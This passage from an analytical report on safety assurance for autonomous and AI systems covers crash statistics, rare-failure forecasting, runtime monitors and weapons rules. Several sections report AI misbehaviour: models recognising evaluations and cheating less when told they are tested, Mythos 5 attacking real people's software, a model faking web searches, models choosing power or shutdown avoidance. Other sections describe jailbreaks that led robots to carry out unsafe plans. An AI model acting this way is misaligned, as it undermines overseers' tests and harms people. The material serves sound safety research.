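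The evidence on injuries is far stronger, because injuries are common enough to count. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo claims 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Together with the 82% reduction, that implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance alone could shift a count of 185 by about 14% either way, far less than the difference Waymo reports. The reduction Waymo claims in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) is larger but less certain, because serious crashes are rarer.

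Whether the comparison with human drivers is fair is a bigger worry than chance. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A car driven by a person always has somebody inside who could be hurt, so Waymo's injury figures would look better even if its cars drove no better. But empty seats can't explain the whole difference, because Loupia reports that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

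An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That 68% reduction is smaller than the 82% Waymo reports, but the two figures measure different things.

Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the number of crashes per mile fell.

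The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, and some driverless records don't fit that assumption. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 occasions on which four companies' test cars dropped out of autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. For two companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. When the variance doubles, each mile provides about half as much evidence. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish this from no change.

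### Do earlier miles still count after an update?

The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure stays the same throughout, but Waymo's cars did not run the same software for all 271 million miles. Pan and colleagues take the strict view that evidence expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change. Operators should record every change and retest the parts it affects.

If a major update meant that only the latest quarter's 50 million miles counted, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles even with no deaths, more than five times the human rate. An update that doubled the death rate could go unnoticed for years, but a doubling of injury crashes would show up quickly, because Waymo's cars would have about 34 of them in a quarter at the rate it reports.

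Counting miles driven before an update as evidence for the new version requires an assumption, usually that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini helped to develop, shows how much confidence that assumption adds. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with an opinion about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. This normally requires a probability for every possible rate. A conservative assessor instead states only the beliefs they can defend, and assumes the least favourable opinion consistent with them.

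Take a frozen pump whose maker has issued an update. The hospital wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1 dose in 10,000 is dangerous. Its assessor is 90% confident that the updated pump's rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and has no view about the other 10%. In the least favourable case, that 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000, because this is the unacceptable rate that a short test is least likely to expose. The 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000. After *n* safe doses,

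confidence = 0.9 × e^(−n/100,000) / [0.9 × e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1 × e^(−n/10,000)].

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 safe doses. The rule of three, which ignores earlier evidence, requires 30,000, though its 95% means something slightly different.

| Assessor's confidence in the update before new tests | Safe doses needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
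| 95% | 0 |

In the last row the assessor needs no tests, so the result depends entirely on where the 95% came from. One possible source is the maker's record. If the maker's last 60 updates were all harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the chance of a harmful one. But this works only if the next update is of the same kind and someone would have noticed a harmful update among the 60.

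*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020), by Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues, showed that partial credit can also make an assessor too optimistic, even when the new software is certain to be better. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old pump never gives a dangerous dose and a 10% chance that one in 1,000 of its doses is dangerous. The assessor applies the same odds to the new pump, which then gives 3,000 safe doses. A pump with one dangerous dose in 1,000 would do that only 5% of the time, so the chance that the new pump is that bad appears to fall from 10% to under 1%.

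But the update may have made a bad pump only slightly better, so that it now gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 doses. That fault is still unacceptable but harder to find, because such a pump would get through 3,000 doses safely 74% of the time. The chance that the hospital has one is still about 8%.

### The pump that keeps learning

Suppose a hospital has 50 pumps that relearn their limits together every night and give a total of 1,000 doses a day. If each night's limits count as a new device, each device gets one day of evidence, and the upper bound never falls below 3 in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% confident in every update would still need more than eight days to collect 8,300 doses, and the limits would have changed eight times by then.

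The hospital could let the pumps learn once a month instead. A month's 30,000 safe doses would lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, but only at the end of the month, when new limits would replace the old ones.

The hospital would do better to compare new limits with the old ones before they take effect. Suppose the pumps have given 300,000 safe doses under the old limits. The hospital runs the new limits on the logged requests and finds that the decision changes for 2% of them. The old evidence still applies to the other 98%, which contribute at most 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the chance of a dangerous dose. The hospital has no evidence about the changed decisions, so it tests 6,000 of them on simulated patients. If all are safe, the changed decisions contribute at most 0.02 × 3/6,000, which is also 1 in 100,000. With 6,000 new tests instead of hundreds of thousands, the hospital has shown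 that the total chance is at most 2 in 100,000. It can be at least 90% confident of this, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

This depends on the simulations being realistic and on nurses and patients continuing to make the same kinds of request, which they may not do once the limits change. Small nightly changes also add up, so the hospital should compare each new set of limits with those in force when it collected the evidence, not just with the previous night's.

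Pan and colleagues suggest treating every change a system makes to itself as a repair, with its own version number, new tests, and a comparison of failures before and after the change. That comparison will miss some harmful updates. If one night's update makes 1 dose in 500 dangerous, there is a 14% chance that all 1,000 of the next day's doses will be safe. Sixty nights without visible trouble therefore don't show that all sixty updates were harmless.

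### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Developers of language models test them on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful answer, there could still be up to 3 million harmful answers per billion prompts, at 95% confidence by the rule of three.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each prompt by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. A model may refuse a request every time a tester tries it, yet have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and use the most dangerous test prompts to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set:

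1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share that stands for one prompt in the whole deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

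The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If it holds, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example the factor is one half:

| Number of prompts | Logarithm (base 10) of the worst prompt's probability | Probability that the worst prompt succeeds |
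|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in a thousand |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | −0.75 | 18% |

A tester with 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures here and could still forecast trouble at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they saved computation by measuring the chance of one particular harmful answer rather than any harmful answer.

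The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

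Prompts with a small risk of harm also matter, because the risks accumulate. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that gave a model a role, such as medical or sales assistant. They forecast how likely the model was to choose an option such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown under the worst of these instructions. The forecasts were close, off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers warn that a model's answers may not match what it does in more open situations.

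The method assumes that deployment prompts differ from test prompts only in number. This assumption fails when attackers learn from each refusal or people find new uses for a model. The forecast also relies on ten prompts, so it is sensitive to which ones happened to be in the test. The checks covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while going from a thousand prompts to billions means a factor of a million or more. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but nobody has checked. A new version of the model has new elicitation probabilities, so developers would have to measure them again.

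### Replaying old conversations

Old prompts remain useful for testing after the model changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a test that uses real conversations with an earlier model. The researchers removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replies, and after release compared the counts with what happened in use.

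Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, replaying usually predicted whether they would become more or less common. For GPT-5.4, its rate forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and were no more accurate overall. An earlier version's record was often a good forecast for the next one, which gives some support to partial credit. But that record was least useful for the behaviours that changed most, where a regulator would need the forecast.

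The largest forecasting error involved a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

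Replaying past conversations is unlikely to find very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

### When a system recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that a system fails as often in use as it does under test, which may not be true of a system that can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional set of tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

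The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as people intend. Help Net Security reported at the release that the model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

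A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, has a stricter measure, which uses tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shapes a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this appeared to happen in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic barely estimates how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour, which a forecaster would need to know.

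Experiments conflict on whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative test that added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If real use resembles the version without the line, a tester who saw only the 7% would underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

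OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The effect of stating the purpose may explain part of the disagreement, because the line added for Fable 5.2 revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

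In the worst case, good behaviour in a recognised test is no evidence about behaviour in use. Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests but recognises 96% of them as tests. Only the other 400 then count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. Even that bound may be too low, because the 400 tests the model did not recognise may not be typical.

It can be hard to tell whether a newer model has improved. AISI and Anthropic both investigated an incident in July 2026 in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real people's software during a security test. Newer models behaved better when investigators recreated the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they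 recognised the test.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. In AISI's report on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly takes real people for part of a test could make the same mistake in use, so the report recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

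AISI has built a tool that makes test environments more like real ones, and OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. Tracking works for behaviour that occurs in use often enough to be counted. But for a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, developers would have almost no cases from which to estimate the gap.

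## Bounding behaviour that cannot be predicted

The 14-milligram cap that the pump's learning could not alter also prevents huge overdoses caused by faults that testing missed. Similar limits can restrict where a system runs, which commands reach its motors or how much money it spends. Each limit depends on a few simpler predictions, such as how well a robot's brakes will work.

### Where a system may run

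The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system may run. For a driverless taxi, it might be the streets of one city, at up to 40 miles an hour, without snow. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with "high autonomy" as one that its operator can safely leave alone to perform all its planned functions under certain circumstances, such as within a certain area. The paper notes that narrowing a system's tasks may allow it more autonomy.

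The maker chooses the domain, but the validity envelope depends on evidence of where the system performs acceptably. A careless maker can therefore declare a domain much larger than the envelope.

Vassev and Hinchey, in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* (2017), argue that the situations an adaptive system might meet are nearly infinite, so designers should confine it to places where they can list the situations or at least sort them into types. Their examples include trains and homes with only a few sensors. They also propose setting a range of permitted adaptation that only people could widen.

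A domain protects people only if somebody or something notices when the system is about to leave it. A car can detect snow, but a pump cannot detect kidney failure that nobody has entered in the patient's record. The car also needs something safe to do if it starts snowing while it is on a motorway.

### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance keeps a system within proven limits during operation by checking its actions and switching to a simpler safe controller when needed. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. It has an unproven controller that does the job well, a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe, a monitor, and a switch. Many times a second, they go through these steps:

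1. The unproven controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the system would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from there. It either looks up the position in a set of safe positions that engineers worked out beforehand, or simulates the fallback's manoeuvre.
4. If the fallback could, the switch lets the command through. If not, the fallback takes over.

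Suppose the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The monitor passes only commands that lead to another such state, and when it rejects a command, the fallback can take over from the current one. The fallback can therefore always keep the system safe, whatever commands the unproven controller issues.

The check has to look ahead because a system can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

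The fallback does not have to do the main controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery robot's fallback can simply brake, even though braking alone would not complete a delivery.

Engineers may not need to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each of the fallback's plans during operation. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last one that passed.

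In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to a neural network when it is safe, and retrains the network during operation to make it safer. One of the test cases was an artificial pancreas, which is similar to the insulin pumps that learn their users' needs.

Runtime assurance is especially useful for adaptive systems because engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when the main controller changes. When a car maker updates its driving software, much of the evidence from earlier miles no longer applies, but a proof about the monitor, the fallback and the brakes still holds. The update may change how often the fallback takes over, and so how useful the car is. Engineers need a new proof only if they change something the old one relied on, such as the car's weight.

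### How much room a robot needs

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot has a top speed of 2 metres a second and is steered by a planner that keeps learning. Its brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after an obstacle comes too close, and then slow it by 2 metres a second every second. At top speed, it travels 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres during the delay. Braking from speed *v* at rate *a* takes a distance of v²/(2a), or 4/4 = 1 metre. The robot therefore needs at most 1.4 metres to stop, whatever its planner has learned.

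If the monitor applies the brakes whenever a wall directly ahead is 1.4 metres away, the robot cannot hit the wall. Nobody has to predict whether the planner will turn. The monitor needs values for the speed, the delay and the grip of the floor, because the required distance depends heavily on them.

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 1 metre a second, dry floor | 0.45 m |
| 2 metres a second, dry floor | 1.4 m |
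| 2 metres a second, wet floor that halves the braking | 2.4 m |
| 2 metres a second, dry floor, person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second | 3.2 m |

In the last row, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and the person covers 1.8 metres in that time. Even after it stops, the robot cannot prevent the person from walking into it.

The robot's sensors also limit its speed. If it can see only 1 metre past a corner, it must slow to about 1.6 metres a second to be sure of stopping before it hits anything just out of sight.

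### Two F-16s

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and pulls up when that path, plus a margin, meets the terrain. It therefore did not have to predict that the pilot would pass out. The unproven controller here was a person, but the same calculation would work if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

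Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a gentler method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, their software mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have on the fallback's simulated path, a level turn back the way it came, and *β* sets how early the software intervenes. λ is almost 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 when *h* reaches 0, where the fallback has full control.

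In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft never left its permitted airspace. On their own, 14 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence, so the case for the software depends mainly on its mathematical proof.

The proof, however, applies to a simplified model with no wind, in which the jet is a single point with simple controls. In the tests, the g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model's. Singletary and colleagues still count every test as a success, and suggest a stricter limit on commands or a better model to prevent the overshoots.

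### A range that is right 90% of the time

A robot that kept 3.2 metres from everyone could hardly move in a busy corridor, even though few people there are walking towards it. It could pass closer if it could predict where each person will be by the time it stops, and how wrong that prediction might be.

Conformal prediction puts a range around the forecasts of any model, including one that nobody understands. Suppose the hospital has recordings of 99 people that it did not use to train the model. It has the model predict each person's position 1.2 seconds ahead and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.5 metres, the robot draws a circle with that radius around each new prediction and stays outside the circle.

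The circle will contain the next person 90% of the time. Together with the 99 old errors, the new one makes 100. If the new person is no different in kind from the others, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It fits inside the circle if it ranks 90th or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. For a target miss rate *α* and *n* recorded cases, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the general formula

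coverage = ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and an *α* of 0.1, 89.1 rounds up to 90, so the coverage is 90/100.

Higher coverage requires more data. Using the largest of 99 errors as the bound gives 99% coverage, while 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 cases. The method would therefore still need a very large amount of data to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion failure rates required in aviation.

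The 90% is also an average over everyone the robot meets. If a tenth of them are children, the circles could contain 60% of the children and 93% of the adults and still be right 90% of the time overall.

The guarantee depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the robot moves to a children's ward where every error is twice as large, the circle will contain only people whose error would previously have been below 0.25 metres. That might be half of them, and the original calculation would not reveal the drop.

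### Correcting the range during use

Gibbs and Candès adjust the range after every forecast. Their method starts with a working miss rate, α₁, and updates it by the rule

α(next) = α(current) + γ × (α − err).

The target *α* stays fixed, *err* is 1 if the last range missed and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the step size. A lower working rate gives a wider range. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, and the working rate settles only when about one forecast in ten misses.

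After *T* forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a starting value of 0.1, the bound is 0.91/100, or about 0.009, after 10,000 forecasts, so between about 9.1% and 10.9% of the ranges will have missed, however people's behaviour has changed. After 1,000 forecasts the bound is about 0.09, which allows a miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

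The bound needs no assumption about the data because the working rate cannot move far below 0 or above 1. If it falls below 0, the range covers every possible outcome, so the next forecast cannot miss and the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next forecast must miss and the rate falls. The total of all the adjustments therefore stays small, which is possible only if misses have occurred at close to the target rate.

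*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction (2025)* describes this guarantee as weaker than the original because it covers only the average over the whole stream of forecasts. A good average can include a dangerous run of misses. Suppose the robot spends 900 forecasts in a quiet corridor without a miss, so its working rate climbs from 0.1 to 1 and its circles shrink to almost nothing. If it then enters a crowded waiting room, in the worst case it could miss 112 times in a row before its circles covered everything. Its overall miss rate would be 11%, close to the target, but at ten forecasts a second it would have been wrong for 11 seconds in a crowd.

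A larger step size ends such a stretch sooner, but it makes the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide. The system also needs quick feedback on whether each forecast was right, which is easy to get when forecasting a person's position a second ahead but hard when forecasting a drug's side effects a month ahead.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, ranges with a fixed setting missed the actual value far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges contained it about 90% of the time. They measured this over two-year windows, which could hide a bad month.

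### When the limits themselves fail

Some systems cannot simply stop. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback might be to fly in a circle, and a spacecraft's might be a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues treat these as the equivalent of a parked car. But an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so the fallback only gives somebody time to solve the problem. Choosing a fallback for an insulin pump is harder, because both stopping and continuing can injure the user. A fixed dose chosen by a doctor may be the best fallback available, but no engineer can prove it safe for a patient whose needs are changing.

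Two limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, one experimental system avoids the ground first and may then enter the airspace. A single fallback designed to handle both dangers can find a better manoeuvre, but costs much more to develop.

Faulty sensors can make a protective system dangerous, as in the two 737 MAX crashes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation failure could make the F-16 system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added checks on the incoming data and required the system not to act when equipment it depends on has failed. Not acting prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the pilot without protection.

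A monitor enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. During some of Singletary and colleagues' flights, the jet lost speed rapidly without breaking any limits, because nobody had set a limit to prevent this. They propose adding limits on the aircraft's angle. Vassev and Hinchey doubt that any list of situations can be complete in an open environment, and note that engineers cannot formally verify behaviour they have not foreseen.

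The delivery robot has the same problem. It can avoid hitting anyone and still stop in front of an emergency exit. Its monitor would classify this as safe because a stationary robot has a stopping distance of zero.

### Robots that follow instructions in words

Blocking an emergency exit is one of the things attackers have made robots do when a language model plans their actions. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system called RoboGuard to prevent this. It works in three stages:

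1. A designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and describes what the robot can do.
2. A language model that never sees the user's instructions applies the rules to a map of the robot's surroundings. It writes exact conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this area".
3. An ordinary program compares the robot's plan with the conditions. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

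The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot whose planner used the language model GPT-4o. They attacked the planner with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The robot carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and fewer than 2.5% with it. RoboGuard did not reduce performance on safe plans.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the third stage always produces a plan that meets the conditions. But a language model writes those conditions, and it may misunderstand the designer or overlook something on the map. The proof therefore gives a weaker assurance of safety than the braking calculation, which keeps the robot from hitting a wall. The 2.5% figure comes from tests and could change with new attacks or surroundings.

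Narrower rules are easier to enforce. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns written laboratory rules into monitors for robots. One monitor blocks any transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, because the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas. Other systems, reviewed in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), remove unsafe actions from a plan and send the language model an explanation of the problem so that it can generate a new plan.

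Checking a plan before it starts cannot catch problems that arise while it is being carried out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) compared six arrangements in 1,000 simulated trials each. The paper's full system caught 96.2% of unauthorised actions, as did two filters that only checked plans beforehand, one of them modelled on RoboGuard. The researchers then introduced problems during the task, such as a person walking into the robot's area or the arm pressing too hard. The two filters detected none of these. The full system, which also watched the robot as it worked, detected 61.3%, and with it the share of cases in which unsafe activity continued fell from 100% to 22.2%.

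That is a large improvement, but the monitor still misses more than a third of violations, so it falls far short of a proven limit on behaviour. The researchers also ran the trials only in simulation, with problems they had chosen themselves.

### Agents with no brakes

A monitor can calculate where a robot will be in a second because the laws of motion are known. No comparable laws describe what will happen after a software agent sends an email, because that depends on who reads it and what they do next. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), many safeguards for language models are filters that score an answer only after the model has written it, then block or rewrite it. The paper recommends building limits into the process that produces the answer, as roboticists do. But someone still has to define the states the agent should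 avoid.

Engineers can do this for things that software can count, for example by capping an agent's monthly spending. Limits on the size and rate of payments also work if somebody is watching. Suppose an agent can make at most 10 payments a minute, each of no more than £20, and a person needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent. The agent can spend at most 10 × 20 × 5 = £1,000 in that time. This amount is the equivalent of the robot's stopping distance. A hundred copies with the same fault could spend £100,000.

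Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback for many agents, since a delayed action, such as a late email, seldom hurts anyone. However, limiting the number of actions gives little protection when a single action can do all the damage, such as sending an email that reveals a password. The only firm limit in that case is to deny the agent access to the password, which also rules out any task that needs it.

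### What limits cost

Every margin of safety takes away some performance. Suppose the hospital cannot tell when its floors are wet and must assume they always are. To stop within 1.4 metres, the robot must slow from 2 metres a second to about 1.5, so a 40-metre corridor takes it 27 seconds instead of 20. In Singletary and colleagues' tests, the F-16 software intervened relatively far above the minimum altitude, where the pilot could still have flown safely. When the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Taking more control away from the pilot would have reduced the bouncing.

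Unnecessary interventions waste time and can annoy people into switching the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the ground-collision system off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out how late the system could act, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery.

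The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on the harm each would cause. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, since a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller is enough, because the monitor and fallback add expense and more parts that can fail or be attacked.

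A cap on the pump's dose means that patients who need more than it allows must wait for an override. If there are many of them, overriding will become a habit, and the cap will offer little protection when the pump selects a dose that really is too high.

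## How existing rules treat unpredictable behaviour

Dose caps protect patients, but a manufacturer may install one only because a law requires it. Laws on autonomous and adaptive systems differ in what they require people to foresee. Diplomats discussing weapons have focused on the effects of an attack, while American and European regulators of medical devices and high-risk AI have focused on how the product will change. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, a manufacturer may have to pay for damage it did not foresee.

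| Rules | What somebody must foresee | Who must foresee it | What happens outside the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rules on autonomous weapons | The effects of an attack in the circumstances of use | The people responsible for using the weapon | They may not use the weapon, or must be able to switch it off |
| US change control plans and the EU AI Act | How the product will change, and how to keep each change safe | The manufacturer | The change may need a new assessment |
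| EU Product Liability Directive | That the product could be dangerous, though not how | Anyone with the most advanced knowledge available | The manufacturer usually pays |

### Weapons: the effects of an attack

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on a "rolling text", which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

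An early version called on states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The group dropped this wording from later drafts. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore it, arguing that human control means little without these qualities.

The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still required a good deal of foresight. It banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. It also recommended that states restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.

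A hypothetical example shows why these restrictions matter. Suppose a weapon searches for and attacks missile launchers, and mistakes 1 civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. If a commander releases it for half an hour over a desert that one lorry will cross, there is a 0.5% chance of a wrong strike. If the commander releases it for four hours beside a motorway that carries 600 lorries an hour, it will encounter 2,400 lorries and mistake about 12 of them for launchers. A limit of two attacks would reduce the wrong strikes to two at most, without making the weapon better at recognising lorries. A commander who did not know how much traffic the road carried could not anticipate the weapon's effects, so the ban would prohibit using it there.

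Under the December text, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone might therefore get better at recognising launchers during a flight, but it could not add lorries to its targets or widen its search area by itself. States should also review later modifications that significantly affect a weapon's expected effects or how it finds and attacks targets, though the text did not define "significantly" in either case.

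### The dispute over "predictable"

The requirements returned in the draft report of July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft's paragraph 39(c) as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how a weapon operates. Paragraph 32 contained the ban on unforeseeable effects. The ICRC wanted states to keep both paragraphs because together they put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

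Before the group's last session, the chair proposed making 39(c) stricter by removing "adequately" and requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records how delegations responded on 2 September.

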